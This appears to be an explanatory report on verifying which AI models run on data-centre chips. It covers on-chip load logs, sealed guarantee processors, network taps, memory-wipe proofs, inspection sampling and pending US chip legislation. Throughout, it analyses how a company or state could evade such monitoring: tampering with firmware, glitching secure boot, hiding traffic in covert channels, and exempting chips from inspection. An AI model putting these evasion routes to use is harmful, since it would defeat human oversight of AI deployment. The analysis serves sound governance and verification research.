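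Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures this total in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Shavit's 10 million fast chips would be 30 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the actual total at more than 15 million. Epoch AI's statement that Google's 5 million made up roughly a quarter of the total implies that the estimate had reached about 20 million by April. For that many, Shavit's check would need about 155 inspectors. Epoch AI also estimates that the total tripled in 2025. If it triples again in 2026, it will reach about 60 million, and the check will need about 460 inspectors.

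These numbers depend on Shavit's assumption that one person can inspect 1,000 chips a year, or about four a working day. That rate seems possible for reading serial numbers and logs at a central site. If a proper search for tampering took two or three days per chip, an inspector might manage only 100 a year, and the world would need ten times as many inspectors.

### From training to deployment

Training a large model takes a minimum amount of computation, so a prover who uses fewer chips has to use them for longer. Running a deployed model has no such minimum. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples fits on eight chips, and a company's staff could use it for only an afternoon.

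The formula can be adapted by starting from the number of chips that ran the model, *n*, instead of calculating it from the size of a training run. Let *w* be the chance that inspecting one of these chips reveals the model. The total number of inspections is then

*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *nw*/*C*)

If the firmware records every load, *w* is 1. If it only takes random snapshots, *w* is 1 − e^(−*ft*) for a model that stays in memory for *t* days. For a fleet of 100,000 chips and 90% detection, with 0.1 snapshots a day where the firmware relies on them, the results are:

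| Chips running the model | What the firmware records | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Every load | 230 |
| 1,000, for one day | Random snapshots | 2,420 |
| 1,000, for one hour | Random snapshots | About 55,000 |
| 100 | Every load | 2,300 |
| Eight | Every load | About 25,000 |
| Eight, for one day | Random snapshots | Impossible |

The figure for eight chips assumes that the verifier never draws the same chip twice. Inspecting a quarter of the fleet misses all eight with a probability of about 0.75⁸, or 10%. If the verifier allowed repeats, it would need about 28,800 inspections. In the last row, even inspecting all 100,000 chips would find the model only 55% of the time, because that is the chance, calculated earlier, that at least one of the eight took a snapshot that day.

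These figures apply directly where inspectors have to visit a chip to read its log, as in a data centre with no outside connection. If the chips report remotely, the verifier already has every log, and an untampered chip's log would show any load of a suspended model. A prover would therefore have to tamper with the chips it used for suspended models, and inspectors would look for those chips. In that case *w* is the chance that an inspector notices the tampering. If inspectors always noticed it, the "every load" rows would still apply.

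The smallest deployment that the verifier can reliably detect is about 2.3*C*/*s* chips. With 1,000 inspections of a fleet of 100,000, this is 230 chips, and with 10,000 inspections it is about 22. So a modest programme can detect a suspended model that is secretly served to many customers, but it would probably miss one running on a single server. To support the claim that nobody ran the model, the verifier would have to inspect so much of the fleet that sampling would save little work.

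A lower chance of detection may still deter a company that has much to lose. With 1,000 inspections a year, a prover that tampered with eight chips would have a 7.7% chance of being caught in the first year. If it kept using the same chips, the chance would rise to about a third over five years.

The verifier also has to decide how soon it needs to find a deployment. If the evidence lasts, 230 inspections spread over a year would find the 1,000-chip deployment by the end of the year. Finding it within a month would take 230 inspections every month, or 2,760 a year.

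Avellar and Grunewald expect that calling in chips at random would add little to the work data centres already do. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the owner of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. Removing another 230 for inspection would be noticeable but manageable. Shavit's figure of 771 would exceed the 450 routine replacements, and 25,000 would be about 55 times as many.

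### Where the assumptions can fail

The formula assumes that every chip is equally likely to be selected. A prover who could keep certain chips out of the draw, by calling them too sensitive to inspect or reporting them as broken, would use those chips for the forbidden model. Exempting 1% of the fleet would be enough to hide the whole 1,000-chip deployment. The verifier should therefore treat any chip the prover can't produce as a suspected violation until the prover explains why it is missing. The prover may also fear that a rival is choosing chips to spy on particular projects. To reassure both sides, each could commit to a secret random number before either reveals theirs, and the two numbers together would determine which chips are inspected.

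The formula also treats inspections as independent, but chips that run the same model are usually close together. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread equally over ten sites, and all 1,000 chips with the forbidden model are at one of them. If the verifier makes its 230 inspections across the whole fleet, it has a 90% chance of finding the model. If it saves on travel by making all 230 at one randomly chosen site, the chance falls to 10%.

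The same problem arises within a server. If the forbidden model runs on all eight chips of one server, inspecting a second chip in the same server adds almost nothing to the chance of detection. The verifier could then reach 90% detection by inspecting one chip in each of 11,250 of the 12,500 servers, instead of 25,000 chips drawn at random. But if the prover learned of this plan, it could spread the model over eight servers. The model would run more slowly, but the chance of detection would fall to about 60%.

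Inspectors' mistakes may not be independent either. If they noticed tampering on a random half of the altered chips, 460 inspections would be about as likely to detect tampering as 230 perfect ones. But a prover would probably use the same method on all 1,000 chips. If the inspectors don't know how to recognise that method, they will miss it however many chips they inspect.

The evidence has to last until an inspector arrives. Shavit says that most hardware attacks leave visible damage, but a prover would look for one that doesn't, such as copying a chip's signing key without opening the chip. The log's records must also survive, since a chip that overwrote them after a month would be of little use to an inspector who came once a year.

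Finally, the formula covers one owner at a time. Suppose ten companies with 100,000 chips each contribute about 31 chips to the training run in Shavit's example. If the verifier makes 771 inspections at only one company, its chance of catching the run falls from 90% to about 21%. Making 771 inspections at each company restores the 90% but requires ten times as many inspections. Shavit suggests treating all owners as a single large one, especially where a government could force its companies to cooperate, but says this is probably feasible only for the largest training runs. A prover running a small deployment wouldn't need partners, because a single server of its own would be enough.

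## Deciding whether to rely on the chip or on monitors outside it

Inspecting more chips doesn't help if a prover can falsify the chips' logs without leaving evidence. The parties must therefore decide how far to trust the logs that the accelerator itself produces. They could instead rely on a separate, simpler processor attached to the accelerator, or record only the data that enters and leaves the AI servers.

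### What only the chip can show

The accelerator's firmware can read the weights directly, whereas an outside device has to infer what the chip is doing from its traffic or power use. Baker and colleagues expect that checks built into the chip could eventually have the smallest margins of error, which matters most for small deployments. For example, a log on the chip would record a suspended model running on an eight-chip server, which makes up 0.008% of the example fleet of 100,000 chips. Any estimate of the fleet's total work would miss that model, because its share is smaller than the estimate's margin of error.

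A chipmaker could also add logging to some existing chips faster than anyone could install new equipment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) ranks firmware and software changes as the quickest ways to modify accelerators. But such changes depend on the chip's existing security.

### The record of hardware security

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips:

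| Obstacle | What it means for a load log |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Researchers with small budgets have defeated the protections of leading companies |
| Weak security practices | Chipmakers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products |
| Speed competes with security | Fixing a flaw can slow the chip or delay its release |
| Untrusted suppliers | A designer or factory could add a hidden way to switch logging off |
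| Untrusted surroundings | The prover controls the building, the power supply and the network |
| Flaws that nobody can patch | The owner may have to replace the chip |

In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's trusted platform module, which had a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA have all had secure boot failures. More recently, the TEE.fail attack made it possible to forge attestations.

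Some products have become more secure. In the early 2010s, iPhone owners could easily get around secure boot, but later the publicly known methods worked only on phones that hadn't been updated in years. That improvement followed years of public attacks. No accelerator has a load log yet, so nobody has attacked one in this way.

Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which the attacker replaces the chip's firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment when secure boot checks the signature. On a chip without suitable protection, the check can wrongly succeed. A prover could use this attack to start an accelerator with firmware that records nothing. Designers can make the attack harder by having the chip repeat the check and compare the results.

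The maker can usually correct a flaw in the firmware by sending out an update, but no update can correct a flaw in the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing the example fleet would cost $3 billion.

### Designers and factories

A regulator may trust an established chipmaker, but a state may not trust one that answers to a rival government. Inspecting the finished chip might not reveal sabotage. MIRI's paper cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit by changing only the impurities that control how its transistors behave. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

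The paper adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Secretly changing a chip's design would still be risky. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know of such a change, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. This helps a verifier who can interview those people or offer them protection, but much less if their own government ordered the change.

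Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, checks built into AI chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair, though they say existing features may turn out to be secure enough. The underlying problem is that the same chip has to run the model quickly and record accurately what it ran. Moving the monitoring to separate hardware lets engineers design that hardware for security alone.

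### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts a small "guarantee processor" next to the accelerator and seals both inside a tamper-evident enclosure. Accelerator designs are usually trade secrets, but the guarantee processor's design would be public, so that each side could examine it and check randomly chosen chips against it.

In the strongest version, every instruction and piece of data on its way to the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor can read. Petrie and Aarne designed the system for a wide range of rules, including limits on the computation used in training. For a load log, it could work like this:

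1. The host sends the weights through the interlock. The guarantee processor hashes them, adds a load record to its own log and signs it.
2. The host declares each operation that the accelerator is about to perform, and which blocks of memory the operation uses.
3. The guarantee processor picks a small random part of the results, recomputes it from the declared inputs and compares the two.
4. If they differ, it records a violation.

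Recomputing results could expose a prover who loads approved weights but computes with other weights disguised as ordinary data, because the recomputed results would not match the prover's. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor powerful enough to check one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the declarations take up 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, which comes to 86 TB a day for the example fleet, compared with 600 MB for its load records. The guarantee processors would therefore have to check the declarations on the spot and keep only a summary.

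The closer the interlock is to the chip's computing units, the more it can observe and the faster it has to work. On an H100, about 3 TB of data a second moves between the computing units and device memory, up to 900 GB a second between neighbouring GPUs, and up to 128 GB a second over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if the interlock also encrypted the data, it would use about 11% of the chip's computing power for device memory traffic, 3% for traffic between GPUs, and 0.5% for PCIe traffic.

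They recommend starting with the network card, which connects the server to the rest of the data centre. Other companies can make this part, and Amazon already uses its own. However, weights that the host loads from a local disk never pass through the network card. The card would have to read them back from the AI chip's memory, and a skilled attacker might falsify the data on its way to the card. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading that memory, so NVIDIA might have to change the mode.

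### How strong is the enclosure?

An enclosure for a load log only needs to reveal tampering, so it doesn't need the battery and self-destruct mechanism required to disable a chip as soon as someone breaks in. One design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls and derives the processor's secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the processor can no longer derive the key it needs to sign records.

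Cooling makes this difficult. A single B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are also a problem, because opening enclosures would give the prover regular opportunities to tamper. If 2% of chips fail each year, an enclosure around eight of them has a 15% chance of containing a failed chip within a year, and one around 72 has a 77% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the system can keep running after a few failures.

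In April 2025 only four products had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification scheme for security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They think states would struggle to do this undetected to a large share of a data centre's accelerators. An enclosure therefore gives better evidence against a large secret deployment than against a model hidden on one server.

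Rival states would also have to agree on who makes the guarantee processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests either a joint design or two processors that do the same job, one built by each bloc. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one placed inside the other. In that report's illustrative figures, this duplication raises the added cost from 5% to 10%.

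In the proposal, the device locks itself if the two processors disagree, so either bloc could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor fail. A load log could avoid this danger by having the two processors sign separate records. A mismatch would then lead to an inspection while the chip kept running.

### Recording the traffic instead

MIRI's design, by Naci Cankaya, needs no chip that both sides trust. It divides the accelerators into pods of perhaps a few hundred, each with a monitored network connection to the outside. A tap on that connection then records the traffic:

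1. The tap copies the passing data, hashes it in groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. Its circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it, and it does not interpret the data.
2. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
3. The signal passes through equipment that belongs to the prover, which converts it from light to electricity and back. This removes any message hidden in its timing or wavelength.
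4. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's equipment, which checks that the hashes came through unchanged. Both sides store them.
5. The prover keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which files and requests.

The verifier can later choose some of the hashes and demand the data they were computed from, for checking in trusted clusters. The tap doesn't add timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

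Both sides have to inspect the splitters, but a splitter can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, with no circuits in which to hide anything.

When an operator loads a model from storage outside the pod, the weights cross the tap. But the tap hashes arbitrary slices of traffic, so its hashes would not match the digests in the model registry. The trusted clusters would first have to reassemble the file and compute its root. They could then rerun some of the recorded requests to check that the pod was using those weights.

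This method also covers internal deployments, because staff outside the pod have to send it prompts and receive its answers. To avoid the tap, a company would need another way to get data in and out, such as radio signals or variations in the power supply. According to MIRI's paper, holding such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

Such a limit would stop a company from secretly serving millions of customers. But one kilobit (125 bytes) a second can carry about 30 tokens of English text a second, enough for an employee to hold a conversation with the model. To rule out all use of a suspended model, the verifier would have to block hidden channels far more thoroughly than the design is meant to.

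Training is harder to monitor this way because much of its traffic passes only between accelerators. Baker and colleagues point out that tapping every link between chips would require changing proprietary hardware, some of it in the same package as the chip. The verifier would also need the decryption keys for any encrypted links.

Much of the equipment for monitoring chips from outside already exists for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, for example, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. Nobody has yet combined the parts into a system that can withstand a hostile state. One missing part is a filter with fixed circuits that removes hidden messages from network packets. The most advanced version so far runs on a programmable switch instead.

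### Emptying the memory first

A tap can't record a model that was already inside the pod when monitoring began, so the verifier can have the prover erase everything in the pod and prove that it has done so. Any weights the pod uses afterwards must have come in past the tap, unless the prover brought them in another way.

The proof works by filling the memory with data that leaves no room for anything else:

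1. The verifier sends a random starting value.
2. The server uses it to compute a value for every location in its memory. Each value depends on several others:
 *L*(*n*) = *H*(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*ₖ))
 where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the locations whose values must come before *n*.
3. The verifier asks for the values at random locations and allows only a very short time for each answer.

A server that kept hidden weights would not have room for all the values. It would have to recompute the missing ones when asked, which would be too slow because the values depend on one another in a chain. If it kept one 17.5 GB shard in a GPU with 94 GB of memory, about 19% of the values would be missing, and 23 random requests would have a 99% chance of hitting at least one of them.

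*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a test of this method by the engineering company Amodo Design. The analysis allows one millisecond for an answer, and the test machine's processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time. The team therefore arranged the values so that replacing a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

| Memory to erase | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 1 TB disk | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
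| GB200 tray without its disks | About 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on H200 hardware |
| GB200 tray with 15 TB of disks | About 24 hours | Scaled up from the single disk |

A GB200 tray is one of the server units in NVIDIA's rack-sized systems. The disks take so long because they write quickly only at first. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 MB a second but averaged about 160. Spreading the 15 TB over eight disks and writing to them all at once might cut the wipe to about three hours, if the tray could compute the values fast enough.

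Wiping a tray once a month would take up about 0.1% of its working time without the disks and 3.3% with them. Keeping the disks outside the pod, so that anything loaded from them had to cross the tap, would reduce the lost time. Amodo Design plans to study such layouts.

The prover also has to wipe all the linked devices at the same time, or it could move hidden weights from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey lists erasing it as an unsolved problem.

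Some memory can't be wiped, because the server needs it to run the wiping program. samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GiB, which is too small for a 17.5 GB shard but big enough for an adapter that undoes a model's safety training. If each tray kept 1 GiB, 33 trays could together hold a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model at four bits per weight.

MIRI's paper also suggests short checks during normal work. The verifier would request random pieces of the weights that the prover has declared to be in memory, and time the replies. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Nobody has shown that a device on the network can reliably tell the two apart. Even if it could, a correct reply would show only that the declared weights were present, not what else was in memory.

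### How the options compare

| | Log on the chip | FlexHEG | Network taps and wipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Device memory | Data passing through the interlock, and any memory it can read | Traffic into and out of a pod |
| What the verifier must trust | The accelerator's maker, firmware and key | A small processor with a public design, and its enclosure | Its own taps and audit computers, and the people guarding the cables |
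| Use with existing chips | Only if their hardware is secure enough | Possibly, through the network card | Yes, in principle |
| Added cost | Small for new firmware, very large for new chips | Should stay within 1–2%, or 5% where the law requires it | Should stay below 10%, ideally 1% |
| Main weakness | An attack on the chip that leaves no trace | A broken enclosure or false memory readings | Small jobs that need little communication |
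| Progress so far | Parts exist, but no accelerator has the log | Early design | Parts exist, but nobody has combined them |

The percentages for flexHEG and the taps are goals, and nobody has measured either cost at scale. For the example fleet, 1% of the price of the chips is $30 million and 10% is $300 million. In its cost estimate for taps, MIRI assumes that total traffic is at most 100 times the traffic from customers' requests, which nobody has confirmed for a real AI data centre.

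The options also work well together. Suppose a chip's log shows that it loaded an approved model at nine o'clock. If the pod had been wiped just before, the tap should have recorded about 140 GB of matching data going in. A prover who wanted to run a different model would have to falsify the log and also explain the traffic.

### A regulator and a domestic company

A regulator can usually accept weaker hardware than a rival state can, because the regulator can search a company's offices, question its staff under oath and impose fines. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, commercial companies would probably attack such systems mainly through software, and existing features such as signed firmware and secure boot could stop much of this. Petrie and Aarne also think that attested software may be secure enough for domestic rules, because a company would struggle to hide a major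 effort to defeat it.

So a regulator could start before any accelerator keeps a log, by requiring companies to load models through attested software in confidential virtual machines and comparing the attested records with the cloud provider's bills. Providers already record how many chips each customer used and for how long. If the bills showed 100,000 chips and the attested records covered only 90,000, the company would have to explain the other 10,000.

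Attestation is weaker evidence when a company designs its own accelerators, as Google and OpenAI do, because the company controls the firmware and possibly the keys that certify the chips. The regulator would need outside experts to review the logging code and an independent body to certify each chip's key.

In the long run, the log on the chip looks like the best choice for a regulator. It can reveal small deployments, and the regulator can use inspections and employees' reports to make up for some of the log's weaknesses. But chipmakers have little commercial reason to build it, so somebody has to require it.

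### Two rival states

A state can open a chip in a laboratory and alter its circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes doing this to thousands of chips one by one as economically implausible. The greater danger is a change at the design stage or in the factory that affects an entire production run. Inspecting more chips would not help, because every chip would have the same flaw and look normal.

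Rival states should therefore treat an on-chip log as supporting evidence and not let an agreement depend on it alone. Network taps suit them better because each side can rely on equipment it built itself. FlexHEG could later provide more detail if they can agree on a processor and an enclosure.

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Interviews and whistleblower protections could start sooner. A first agreement would probably have to rely on these, along with inspections and intelligence, and cover only very large deployments.

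Baker and colleagues think that monitors outside the chip suit the early years of an agreement, when missing a small amount of undeclared computing might not matter much. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, missing the same amount will allow more dangerous work to go undetected. States that began with these monitors might therefore need something more precise later.

### How long it would take

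The published estimates cover different things:

| Project | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Controls built into AI chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to become widespread |
| A first tamper-evident enclosure | 1 to 3 years |
| FlexHEG, if it fits easily into existing servers | 2 to 4 years |
| FlexHEG built into new accelerators | 3.7 to 7.9 years before older chips stop mattering for frontier development |
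| Network taps | A goal of weeks or months for installation |

The first estimate comes from a study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the last from MIRI, and the others from Petrie and Aarne. In a separate 2025 report, MIRI estimated that on-chip weight logging was one to five years away.

Petrie and Aarne put the cost of developing flexHEG at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts total 42 to 82 person-years, not counting the work of fitting them together. If the system has to check complicated rules, that adds at least ten more. They hoped for large-scale use by 2027, but a year after their report, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described flexHEG as at an early design stage. If a chipmaker began work on the built-in version in December 2026, the estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

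Even that may be too optimistic for a log of deployed models, because the estimate assumes that old chips stop mattering once they are too slow to train the most advanced models. Those chips can still run such models. If the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of April 2026 would make up less than 4% of it after three years, but could still run 2.5 million copies of a model that needs eight H100s.

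An agreement could have these older chips gathered in monitored data centres fitted with taps. It could also require owners to destroy some of them. Without such measures, a prover could keep logs on its new chips and run a suspended model on the old ones.

### Backdoors and surveillance

Governments and companies may fear that a monitoring system will do more than its maker says. A state could suspect that the maker had included a secret way to read the state's data or shut down its chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. It argues that a flaw in physical protection could be even harder to spot, because engineers understand physical protection less well than cryptography.

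The usual response to the risk of a backdoor is to publish the design and have rival experts justify every choice to one another. This makes a backdoor harder to hide, but the parties still have to check that the finished chips match the design.

A log doesn't need the power to stop a chip, which removes one objection to relying on the chip, but whoever can update the firmware could add that power later. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip accept an update only if enough of the parties sign it, such as three out of five. This would prevent any government from changing the rules alone, but it could also delay an urgent security fix if the parties disagreed.

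*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments could use monitoring hardware to spy on citizens or suppress legitimate activity, and that companies may worry about their trade secrets. Hidden digests and trusted clusters can protect much of this information. Baker and colleagues would also limit monitoring to very large users of computing power, so most businesses and researchers would not be monitored. But finding a dangerous model on a single server would require the verifier to monitor small users too.

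Countries that import their chips are also concerned about remote controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that such controls would give the few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computers. A system that only keeps records is less threatening, but importing countries would still want a say in who can read the records and who can change the firmware.

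### Chip-security legislation in the United States

Congress is considering rules on where chips are, but not on which models they run. By November 2026, the Senate had added three bills on chip exports to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One of them is the Chip Security Act, the anti-smuggling bill that a House committee passed in March.

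Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the three measures in the final defence package. They were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

Accounts of the Chip Security Act differ on how much it would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a House committee's statement, says the bill would require verifying the location of advanced chips. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and would accept some of their existing security practices. Both accounts could be right if companies had to check where their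 chips were but could choose how. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* noted in 2025 that the bill did not specify a method, and that chipmakers seemed to dislike it.

A location check can't detect a foreign customer who rents chips over the internet, since the chips never move. According to The Korea Times, the White House added provisions to another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, on Chinese access to US chips in overseas data centres. A load log could help enforce such a rule by showing which models the rented chips had held. None of the reported provisions would require a load log, although the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against the misuse of chips.
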